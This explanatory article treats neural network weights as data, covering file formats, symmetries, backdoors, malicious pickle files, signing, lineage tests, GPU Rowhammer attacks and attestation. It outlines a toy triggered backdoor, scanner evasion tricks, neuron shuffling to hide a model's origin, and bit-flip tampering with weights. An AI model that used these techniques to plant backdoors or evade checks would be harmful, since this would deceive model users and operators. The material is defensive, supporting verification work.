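# Neural network weights as data: reading, editing, verifying and protecting them

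## What a weights file is and how it differs from a program

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The result is a long list of numbers. Together with the architecture, the fixed sequence of operations that uses these numbers, the list determines the output for every input. California's law on frontier AI, as given by the National Law Review, defines a model weight similarly, as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training" and that shapes how the model turns inputs into outputs. Under the law, large developers are also expected to guard unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer.

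Weights are stored in ordinary files, so anyone who has them can copy, compare and sign them like any other data. But nobody can read the weights to find out what the network does, the way a programmer can with source code, and that is the main reason models are hard to inspect, change or vouch for.

### What a checkpoint holds

A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint and usually takes up several files. For example, one checkpoint on Hugging Face, a widely used public host for open models, has its weights in four large files. It uses the architecture of Qwen2, part of Alibaba's Qwen family of language models. The checkpoint also comes with an index, a short configuration file and the files of the tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens.

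Weights files have a simple structure. In safetensors, a common format documented in Hugging Face's *Safetensors*, the first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The format was designed mainly to exclude executable code, because pickle, the older default of the PyTorch library, can run arbitrary code when someone opens a file. The loader does not check the values of the numbers and accepts even infinities. The "safe" in the name therefore refers only to loading, and a valid safetensors file can still hold a malicious network.

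The configuration gives the dimensions. For the Qwen2 checkpoint, these include an internal width of 3,584 and an intermediate width of 18,944, so a single array connecting the two holds about 68 million numbers. Modular, a company that makes software for running models, shows the configuration of DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and 256 specialist sub-networks, 8 of which process any one token. Modular also warns that configuration files leave things out. For example, an extra normalization step in Google's Gemma 3 appears only in the model's source code. A checkpoint is therefore incomplete without conventional software that supplies the missing steps.

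### How the numbers become outputs

That software is the inference engine. vLLM, a popular one, reads the configuration, the tokenizer and the weights, and from then on does arithmetic.

Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A layer takes in a list of numbers and computes many sums of them, each multiplying the numbers by a different set of weights and sometimes adding a learned constant (a bias). It then passes each sum through a nonlinear function, called the activation function. The simplest common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A weighted sum with its nonlinearity is a neuron, and the values that neurons produce on a given input are activations, which the next layer takes as input. Without the nonlinearity, stacked layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent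 to one.

Language models alternate such layers with attention layers, which give each position in a text information from earlier positions. The engine uses the weights to compute a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into proportions, and mixes the earlier positions' values in those proportions.

Two neurons are enough to show most of what follows. Let the input be a single number x, give the neurons input weights 1 and −1, and let the output layer add their results with weights 1 and 1:

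y = 1·ReLU(1·x) + 1·ReLU(−1·x)

For x = 3 the neurons produce 3 and 0, so y = 3. For x = −3 they produce 0 and 3, and y is 3 again. The network computes the absolute value, |x|. Stored as 32-bit numbers, it comes to sixteen bytes and a header. Here are three ways of altering those bytes:

| Change | Input weights | Output weights | Bits changed | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0 | absolute value of x |
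| Swap the two neurons | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | absolute value of x |
| Double the first input weight, halve its output weight | 2, −1 | 0.5, 1 | 9 | absolute value of x |
| Flip the sign of the second output weight | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1 | x |

Flipping one sign bit is the smallest change to the file and the only one that changes the function. It makes the network return −3 for an input of −3. The number of bits that differ between two files is a poor guide to how differently the two networks behave.

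### How people modify checkpoints

Most people start from a released model, called the base model, and alter it rather than train a large model from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and it usually changes many weights by small amounts. For example, the four numbers above might become 1.02, −0.97, 0.99 and 1.01. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the engine adds to the base model's. The common kind is low-rank, which means it stores the change to a large array as the product of two thin ones. A rank-16 adapter for the array of 68 million numbers in the Qwen2 checkpoint needs about 360,000 numbers, roughly half a percent as many. Its owner can distribute it separately or merge it into the base weights. After merging, nearly every number in the large array may differ a little from the original.

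Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory. Four bits allow only sixteen values per weight, so the quantizing program rounds each weight to the nearest of them, relative to some scale. Engines often expand the rounded weights to higher precision just before multiplying, but this doesn't remove the rounding error. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes systems that convert 4-bit weights back to 16-bit ones inside the multiplication.

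A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. The |x| network can have one too. Add a third neuron with a bias:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x − 100)

The new neuron outputs 0 for x up to 100, so the network outputs exactly |x|. Above 100 the neuron activates, and an input of 150 yields 50 instead of 150. Someone who tests every whole number from −100 to 100 will find no error. The −100 is easy to see in a network this small, but in a language model the trigger may be a phrase, and the weights that respond to it may be scattered among billions.

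### Why weights do not read like instructions

Whether a weights file counts as software is partly a question of definition. Santora (2026), in *Is an AI Model Software?*, argues that it does not, because the file contains no conditionals or loops, no processor can run it, and the engine contains all the logic for multiplying matrices and applying activation functions. In a note added on rereading, he allows that one could call the weights the logic, since they play the role of if/else branches. The |x| network supports the note. A programmer would write "if x is negative, return −x, otherwise return x". The network needs both the engine and the weights to implement that rule. The engine supplies ReLU, which does the switching, and the weights 1 and −1 determine which neuron is on for which inputs.

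Nothing in the file marks where the rule is, either. The header names whole arrays, not individual numbers, and a weight's row and column show only which neuron connects to which. Even the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary, as the swap shows.

Programs also tend to keep separate jobs in separate places, so a programmer can delete one function without affecting another. Suppose the |x| network gets a second output, which combines the same two neurons with weights 1 and −1 to return x. Deleting the second neuron now makes both outputs wrong for negative numbers. In a network, each job can depend on several weights that other jobs also use, so deleting the weights behind one job can damage the others.

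Large networks carry this sharing much further, into what researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as "is written in French". The features' directions have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others, which is called interference. The paper's smallest example uses the two neurons of the |x| network. Two features are each present (1) or absent (0), independently, with probability p of being present, and the layer has only one number to store both. It stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A neuron computing ReLU(h) recovers the first feature, and one computing ReLU(−h) recovers the second. This works when at most one feature is present. When both are present, h is zero and both look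 absent.

That failure has probability p². If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, the failure happens once in 400 inputs, and the readout accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 95%, of each feature's variance. A readout without the nonlinearity accounts for at most half, however rare the features are. Sharing therefore works well for a network whose features are mostly absent, but it means that a person can't rely on each number having one meaning. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, that is, respond to several unrelated things. But polysemantic neurons don't imply that there are more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues show that a layer can store two features along perpendicular directions that lie at an angle to the neurons, so that every neuron responds to both features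 even though the features don't overlap.

The swap and the rescaling in the table show that many different files can encode the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes both with one rule. If a layer pair computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are arrays of weights and σ is the activation function, then replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged for any invertible matrix g that satisfies σ(gz) = gσ(z) for every z. Reordering neurons always works if they share an activation function, and a hidden layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for curved functions such as tanh, although Zhao and colleagues list a sign flip that works for tanh. In attention, the "query" and "key" weight arrays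 affect the scores only through their product, so one can multiply an invertible matrix into the first and cancel it in the second.

These lists of symmetries may not be complete. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) treats it as an open question when swapping and rescaling are the only symmetries. Under certain conditions they provably are, and an outsider can then reconstruct the weights up to swapping and rescaling. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups all the settings that symmetries connect into one class, which represents one function. These symmetries make weights files harder to compare. Someone could reorder and rescale a checkpoint until almost every hidden weight differs from the original without altering what the model does, and hide one real change among the harmless ones.

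Weights also tolerate small errors better than instructions do. One wrong bit in a compiled program can turn an addition into a jump to an invalid address. Raising the first input weight of the |x| network from 1 to 1.01 only changes the output for x = 3 from 3 to 3.03. Quantization depends on this tolerance. It applies to small changes in a weight's value, which can alter many bytes, and not to every small change in the bytes, which can alter the value a lot, as the single sign bit in the table shows. Small shifts in very many weights can also add up to new behaviour, which is how fine-tuning works.

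Finally, the file does not fully determine the function, which also depends on the activation function the engine applies. If an engine runs the four weights of the |x| network with tanh instead of ReLU, the two neurons cancel and the output is zero for every input. With SiLU, the activation function in the Qwen2 configuration, the output is x·tanh(x/2), a rounded-off absolute value that gives 2.7 at x = 3.

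Those would be errors, but the results of correct engines also differ, by smaller amounts. Computers round after each addition, so the order of adding matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 if the subtraction comes first and 0 if the machine first adds 1 to −100,000,000, because rounding loses the 1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the 16-bit formats language models commonly use round more coarsely. The order depends on how many requests the server handles at once, and successive generations of Nvidia chips multiply matrices with different internal arithmetic. A tiny difference can change which token is chosen, and the text after it then changes too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mentions that the same open models have performed differently at different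 hosting companies. Rounding could explain this, but so could different prompt templates, quantization and serving software.

Santora takes this dependence as proof that the model is not software, because changing everything around the file changes the results even when the file's checksum stays the same. But his list of surrounding changes wrongly includes quantizing from 32 bits to 4, which changes the weights themselves. If the engine quantizes them in memory after loading, the file on disk keeps its checksum while the machine runs different weights.

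### The compiled-binary analogy

In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in the online journal Distill, Chelsea Voss and colleagues compared understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a large compiled program. The weights are the assembly instructions, and the neurons are roughly the registers or variables they act on. Chris Olah, a co-author, extended the comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), describing the architecture as the processor or virtual machine and the activations as its memory.

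The analogy between weights and a program largely holds. Both are finite descriptions of behaviour on more inputs than anyone could list, which is why reading them is attractive. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little without knowing what x and y stand for, and the same is true of a weight between two neurons. Weights in the first layer of an image model are easy to interpret because they connect to known colours. In deeper layers, the analyst must first work out what the neurons at both ends respond to. The Distill article does this partly with synthetic images that excite a given neuron, which it compares to automatic variable names.

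It can be misleading to judge how an early neuron affects a much later one by multiplying the weight arrays between them and ignoring the nonlinearities. For the |x| network, the product is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, which wrongly suggests that the output does not depend on x. *Visualizing Weights* reports the same cancellation in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where earlier neurons excite some boundary-detecting neurons in one context and inhibit them in another.

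The analogy between weights and a compiled binary is weakest on where each comes from. Engineers design a program, write its source code and compile it. Olah says in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that a neural network goes directly from a training objective to parameters, with nothing like source code in between. A decompiler for ordinary programs tries to recover source code that once existed, and its makers can check it against programs whose source they have. A trained network usually has no such original to check against. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* describes training as a compiler whose source is data, and adds that no one can write the weights by hand. That is too strong for small networks, such as one that computes |x|. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examined a game-playing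 network that a language model had written like a program. It used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, whereas ordinary training sets nearly all of them.

The comparison between a weights file and a program is also weak when it comes to memory. Reverse engineers rely on most bytes in a running program holding one thing each, but a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Olah considers this a more serious problem than the lack of tidy modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, he argues, but one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be far worse. Networks are also specified less exactly, since an architecture fixes the result of a layer only up to rounding, while a processor's manual fixes the result of an integer addition to the last bit.

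### Four questions in "verifying a model"

"Verifying a model" can refer to any of four questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A hash (a short fingerprint that changes when any bit of the file does) and a publisher's signature on it can show whether a file is the one that was published. They check only the bytes, so the |x| file with its neurons swapped fails even though it behaves identically, and a file that already had a backdoor at publication passes.

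A correct copy of the weights file on disk proves little about what a remote server is running. The server's operator may have loaded a quantized version, attached an adapter, or used an inference engine that produces slightly different results.

Neither bytes nor server records help establish what the network does. Tests cover only the inputs that the tester thought of, and no test with an input between −100 and 100 exposes the third neuron in the backdoored network. Reading the weights could in principle cover every input, but superposition makes them hard to interpret.

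Whether a weights file has been changed depends on which earlier version it is compared with. An inspector who has the base model can subtract one set of weights from the other, but must then tell tampering from legitimate fine-tuning. Without the base model, the inspector has to look for signs of interference in the weights. A model that nobody has changed since its release may still contain a backdoor that came from the training data and that its developer never noticed.

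## Checking that a file is the one its publisher released

Ordinary software security tools work well for checking that a downloaded file matches the published one. The publisher hashes every file in the checkpoint, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user checks the signature and recomputes the hashes before loading anything. Before that, the user should choose a file format that cannot run code.

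### Formats that run code on loading

Pickle can run code because a pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter built into Python. Most of the instructions rebuild harmless objects, but some import Python functions and others call them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a short attack in which one instruction fetches posix.system, which runs operating-system commands, and another calls it with text the attacker chose. The command runs while the file is loading, before the network computes anything.

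Attackers have uploaded malicious models to public hubs. According to the blog post *Sign Your Weights* on tianpan.co, the security company JFrog found more than a hundred models on Hugging Face in early 2024 that could run code on loading. One of them opened a remote command line for the attacker. A year later, another company, ReversingLabs, described malicious pickles compressed with 7z instead of the expected ZIP. This prevented PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, from detecting them, but victims could still load the files.

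Scanners also raise many false alarms. PickleScan flagged 177 of the 706 benign files that Qin and colleagues tested. They also found that a file can hide an import by editing Python's table of numbered shortcuts and then referring to the dangerous function by number. Another scanner, ModelScan, missed every file that used this trick. Their own scanner follows how a file uses each imported function. On a benchmark they built themselves, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. Loaders that allow only approved functions can also block benign models. The one in *PickleBall* (2025) blocked 51 of 252.

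Formats that hold only data, such as safetensors and GGUF (a format popular for running quantized models on ordinary computers), avoid these problems, but pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 flagged models and found references to them in 5,040 code repositories, as well as 419 models fine-tuned from them. A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, but these models are clearly being used. *PickleBall* points out that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it. Making the loader refuse pickle is therefore safer than checking that a safetensors file exists.

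### Hashing and signing

Suppose a publisher releases a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, for a total of 16 GB, or 128 billion bits, split into four files of 4 GB. SHA-256, the usual hash function, computes a 256-bit fingerprint of each file, and the manifest lists each file's name with its fingerprint.

If one of the 128 billion bits flips, say in the third file, about half the bits of that file's fingerprint change and the check fails. The other three files still match, so the user knows which file to download again, but not which weight differs or whether the difference matters. For example, if a weight of 0.5 is stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping its lowest bit gives about 0.504, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably wreck the model.

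The manifest should also cover the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model receives. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites backdoors that are entirely in the chat template and don't change the weights.

Hashes alone do not stop an attacker who can replace the files, since the same attacker can usually replace the list of hashes (the manifest) posted next to them. To make such a replacement detectable, the publisher signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one for a different manifest without the private key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for these signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).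 The signature covers the whole manifest and is stored in a separate file, so publishers do not need to repackage the model.

The user still has to know whose public key to trust. OMS allows a bare key, which the user must obtain by some trusted route, or a certificate, in which an authority vouches that a key belongs to a named party. It also works with Sigstore, a signing service that spares publishers from keeping a long-lived private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the steps:

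1. The training workflow or the developer proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity and expires soon after, leaving just enough time to sign one model.
3. The signing program signs the manifest and enters the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that accepts additions but no deletions.
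4. The publisher uploads the model with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

A user can still verify the model a year later, after the short-lived certificate has expired, because the log entry shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. Such logs typically arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that one entry is among a billion takes about 30 hashes. The log does not prevent unauthorized signatures, such as those a rogue employee makes in the company's name, but the company can find them by monitoring the log.

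To verify a signature, the user supplies the model, the signature, the signer's expected identity and the identity provider. It matters most that the identity is correct, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account and the signature will be valid. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com.

### C2PA manifests and bills of materials

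A signed list of hashes does not record how the publisher made the model. One proposed way to record this is to use C2PA, a standard best known for attaching signed histories to photographs and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to datasets, software and models, with credentials for a model, its training data and its outputs. In principle, a user could then trace an output back to a model and the model back to its data.

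An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components, similar to the lists of libraries that software vendors publish. CycloneDX ML-BOM is one format. These inventories are most useful after something goes wrong, because a company that learns of a poisoned dataset can look up which of its models used it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), aims to make such records tamper-proof by signing them, but their accuracy still depends on whoever wrote them.

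### Who signs and who checks

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in NGC, its model catalogue. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically during upload. Authors then don't have to sign models themselves, but the signature can't protect against changes made before the upload.

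There is less evidence about checking. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether AI assistants look at trust signals when they install research software. None of them ran a verification command, including the most expensive hosted model, which cost 70 times as much as the cheapest. The study covered software packages, not weights, but people increasingly leave installation to such assistants. It recommends building the check into the surrounding software instead of relying on the AI model to do it, and this applies equally to a script that downloads weights.

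### Quantized, merged and fine-tuned copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the file its publisher signed. Quantizing a 16 GB model to four bits per weight shrinks it to a little over 4 GB, and no file in the copy matches any hash in the original manifest. The copy may be free of tampering, but the original signature can't confirm that.

The company or volunteer who made the quantized copy could sign it, but the signature would prove only where the copy came from. As Liu and Tsai point out, someone who planted a backdoor while quantizing can also give the result a valid signature. To show that the copy was made from the signed original, somebody has to quantize the original again and compare hashes.

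Liu and Tsai examined how often a quantized file can be checked by repeating the quantization. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained usable weights. For 148 of these, the source weights and calibration data were available in principle. But none of the 198 recorded the software environment that had produced the quantized file, and without that record an honest attempt to repeat the quantization can give different bytes.

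The differences come from rounding. Some processors compute a·b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 comes to 0.09 in one step and 0.1 in two. A quantizer searches for the best scale for each block of weights. When two scales are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks, which changes the stored codes.

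Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories that published their inputs. Using only the repositories' description pages, they matched one. After they added the compiler's rounding setting and, for some models, the precision used for each array, they matched seven on x86 processors. Turning off the one-step calculation made the results agree across the processors they tested and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.06%. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the program most of these publishers use, did not turn it off by default.

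Recomputing the calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on sample text, gave values that differed from the published ones by a median of about 0.005%. That was enough to change 141 of one model's 335 arrays. A publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself and include its hash.

Accepting any copy that is close enough, rather than requiring an exact match, lets an attacker alter the weights undetected. In a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights, about two million randomly placed small edits could pass as ordinary rounding differences. Liu and Tsai needed far fewer changes for a targeted attack. By slightly changing the weights for a single token, they made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistics flagged the edit. Repeating the quantization exactly would catch that edit, but it would miss an attack built into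 the full-precision weights. An attacker can prepare those weights to misbehave only after quantization, and an honest quantizer will then reproduce the attack.

A merge combines the weights of several existing models arithmetically, so someone with the recipe could in principle repeat it too. Repeating a fine-tune exactly would take the training data, their order, the random seeds and matching hardware, and publishers rarely release all of that. Many don't even name the model they started from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declared a base model, although some of the others presumably don't have one.

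### Testing whether two checkpoints share ancestry

When exact matching is impossible, an inspector can still investigate whether one checkpoint descends from another. Comparing weights gives better evidence than comparing outputs, which is unreliable because a model can learn to imitate another without inheriting any of its weights.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that neurons are numbered arbitrarily. Neither random starting weights nor ordinary training favours a particular numbering. If two models began from unrelated random weights, neuron 17 in one is no more likely to resemble neuron 17 in the other than any other neuron in the same layer. But neuron 17 in a fine-tuned copy usually still resembles neuron 17 in the original model.

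Their test pairs each neuron in a layer of one model with a similar neuron in the other, one to one, so as to maximize total similarity. If the layer has h neurons and π(i) is the partner of neuron i, the test statistic is the Spearman rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

If every neuron has the same number as its partner, r is 1. If neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 have partners 2, 1, 4 and 3, the squared differences add up to 4 and r is 0.6. For unrelated models, r is close to zero, typically within a few hundredths in a layer of 11,008 neurons, the size used in Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well, and combines the p-values of all the layers.

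Zhu and colleagues applied this test to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small to represent as a 64-bit number. One of the descendants had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B. Comparing outputs worked much less well. By that measure, CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models were.

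Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the test by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version for layers in which two arrays of weights feed each neuron. Shuffling one array without the other would break the model, so this version matches the two models' neurons once by each array and checks whether the two matchings agree. It separated related from unrelated pairs of models even after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but its p-values are no longer mathematically guaranteed.

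Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the matching of neurons altogether. They multiply a layer's output weights by its input weights, M = W₂W₁, which cancels both shuffling and rescaling. In the |x| network the product is 0 for the original, 0 after the swap and 0 after the doubling and halving, but 2 after the sign flip that changes the function. In large networks, training pushes part of M towards a multiple of the identity matrix I, even in unrelated models, so they subtract that part:

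R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, and d is the width of the model. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices, averaged over layers. It is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Compared with its base model | Lineage score |
|---|---|
| Quantized copies, small GPT-2-style model | 0.999 |
| Copies with a merged adapter, same model | 0.998 |
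| Fine-tuned copies, same model | 0.980 |
| Copies with 30–70% of weights removed, same model | 0.937 |
| Models trained to imitate its outputs | 0.002 |
| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama-7B, trained much further from Llama-2-7B | 0.336 |
| Seven unrelated models against Llama-2-7B | at most 0.0004 |

The gap between the scores of related and unrelated models is wide, but the formal evidence is weaker than it looks. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score exceeds that of every unrelated model in the comparison. With seven unrelated models, the lowest p-value the method can guarantee is one in eight. In a small test network, an attacker lowered the score to the threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance. The score also works only for models of the same depth and width, and it doesn't show which of two related models was derived from the other.

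The options are worse without access to the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data, but this requires either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several other models.

Even a perfect lineage test would not show that a copy is harmless. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a triggered output in Microsoft's Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters. Such a copy should score very close to 1 because nearly all its weights are the same as its parent's.

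### What a valid signature covers

If the 16 GB model passes verification, the user knows that someone in control of the named identity vouched for exactly these files, and that the files were unchanged when the verifier read them. Verification does not cover what happens later in memory.

A signature covers only a file's bytes, so it is no evidence that the model is safe or that the signer's own pipeline was clean. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signature would also cover any earlier tampering that went unnoticed. By then, a compromised training library or an insider with write access could have altered the weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) raises the insider risk for companies that build their own models. In the SolarWinds attack on ordinary software, backdoored libraries escaped detection for months, partly because they carried a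 valid digital signature, according to the security company HiddenLayer.

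## Checking that the model being run is the file that was checked

After a file passes its signature check, an inference engine copies the weights into the memory of a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large models, and starts answering requests. The weights can change while they are in GPU memory. People who use the model over the internet receive only text, so they can't inspect the weights.

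### How the running model can differ from the file

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge. A program that reads one row of memory cells many thousands of times in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip bits there. This attack, called Rowhammer, requires permission to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which cloud customers who take turns on a shared card have, but not permission to access the victim's data.

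Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card. They spent about 30 hours on each of four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, and found eight bits that they could flip. They then freed the memory around one of these bits so that an image classifier would load its weights there. They made 50 attempts in about half an hour. In the most damaging attempt, a single flip lowered the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 from 80.3% to under 0.1%. The attack was just as damaging to four other classifiers.

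The flips that did this hit the highest exponent bit of a weight. That bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, which is nearly all of them, so flipping it almost always makes the weight far larger. Flips in the lower-order bits barely affected accuracy. An operator would soon notice a classifier that gets everything wrong, but Lin and colleagues cite earlier attacks on ordinary processors that used bit flips to plant backdoors.

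Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits, which let the GPU repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. On the A6000 it takes up about 6.5% of memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%. ECC stopped the 2025 attack, and NVIDIA recommended it. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to read the rows next to the target much more often. With ECC off, they flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the earlier work.

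With that many flips, several can land in one block. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one crashed the GPU. Three flips in a block can make ECC "correct" the data to a wrong value. After the GPU detects an error, programs can keep using the bad data for about 10 milliseconds. The *GPUThor* team used these weaknesses to gain full control of the machine, which would let an attacker rewrite any weight. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

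Giving each customer a whole GPU prevents one customer from hammering another's memory, but it does not stop a malicious program that a customer runs by mistake from hammering that customer's own memory.

The provider can also save money by serving a smaller model, or a more heavily quantized copy of the right one, under the same name. It can also leave the weights alone and change the serving code, for example by adding hidden instructions to every prompt or editing the replies. Altered chips are another risk. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes a laboratory attack that puts part of a backdoor in the chip's circuits, so tests of the model alone don't detect it.

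### Re-hashing weights in memory

An operator can find flipped bits directly by hashing the weights again while the model is running. The operator first loads the verified file on a trusted machine, hashes each array in memory and keeps the results. The production server then repeats the calculation at intervals and reloads the model if any hash differs. The reference hashes must come from memory because engines often split, join or convert arrays while loading them, so the bytes no longer match those in the file.

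Inference does not change the weights, so a flipped bit normally stays flipped until someone reloads the model, and the next check will find it. With a check every ten minutes, wrong weights would stay in use for five minutes on average. A GPU that reads 800 GB a second needs 0.02 seconds to read a 16 GB model, plus the time to hash it. The *GPUHammer* paper lists checksums among the proposed defences but does not test them.

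The operator has to trust the program that does the hashing. An attacker who controls the machine, or a dishonest provider, can make that program return the stored hashes. Re-hashing is therefore useful to an honest operator but not to a remote customer.

### Attestation

Attestation gives a remote customer signed evidence from the hardware about what a server has loaded. It works roughly as follows:

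1. The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and the hardware records the hashes.
3. The inference software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the record.
4. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs the record together with that number. The provider therefore can't reuse an old report.
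5. The customer checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested software. Without that connection, the provider could show a report from one machine and answer from another.

One report can cover a whole session, so the overhead per reply is small. NVIDIA's version is part of its confidential-computing mode, which assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine and can also make weights harder to steal.

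The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that the key in the chip is still secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign false reports. The customer also needs to know which hashes to expect, and the publisher's manifest doesn't supply them for a quantized copy. Liu and Tsai mention a tool, ggufpacker, that packages the inputs of a quantization so that other people can repeat it exactly.

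Attestation also describes the software and weights as they were when the hardware measured them, so a bit that flips an hour after loading does not change the report.

### Why recomputed outputs differ

Another approach is to run the same prompt through the verified file on a trusted machine and compare the reply with the server's. However, a server that is running the verified file often fails a bit-for-bit comparison.

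The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258.

GPUs usually keep running totals at higher precision, so the errors are much smaller, but they arise in the same way. Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products. When the server has few requests to process, the program may split each sum into pieces so that more of the GPU's cores have work, and then add up the pieces. When it has many requests, one core may compute a whole sum. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together, so a customer's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service.

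Caching can have a similar effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) connects it to diverging outputs and finds that quantization makes the divergence worse.

These differences are repeatable under the right conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained identical bits by fixing the GPU model, the software versions, the quantization format and its code, and the number of GPUs that share each matrix. Different GPUs of the same model produced the same bits. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the results, although the differences began to disappear for longer sequences. One program for quantized weights gave varying results even under fixed conditions, because its parallel threads added their results in whatever order they finished.

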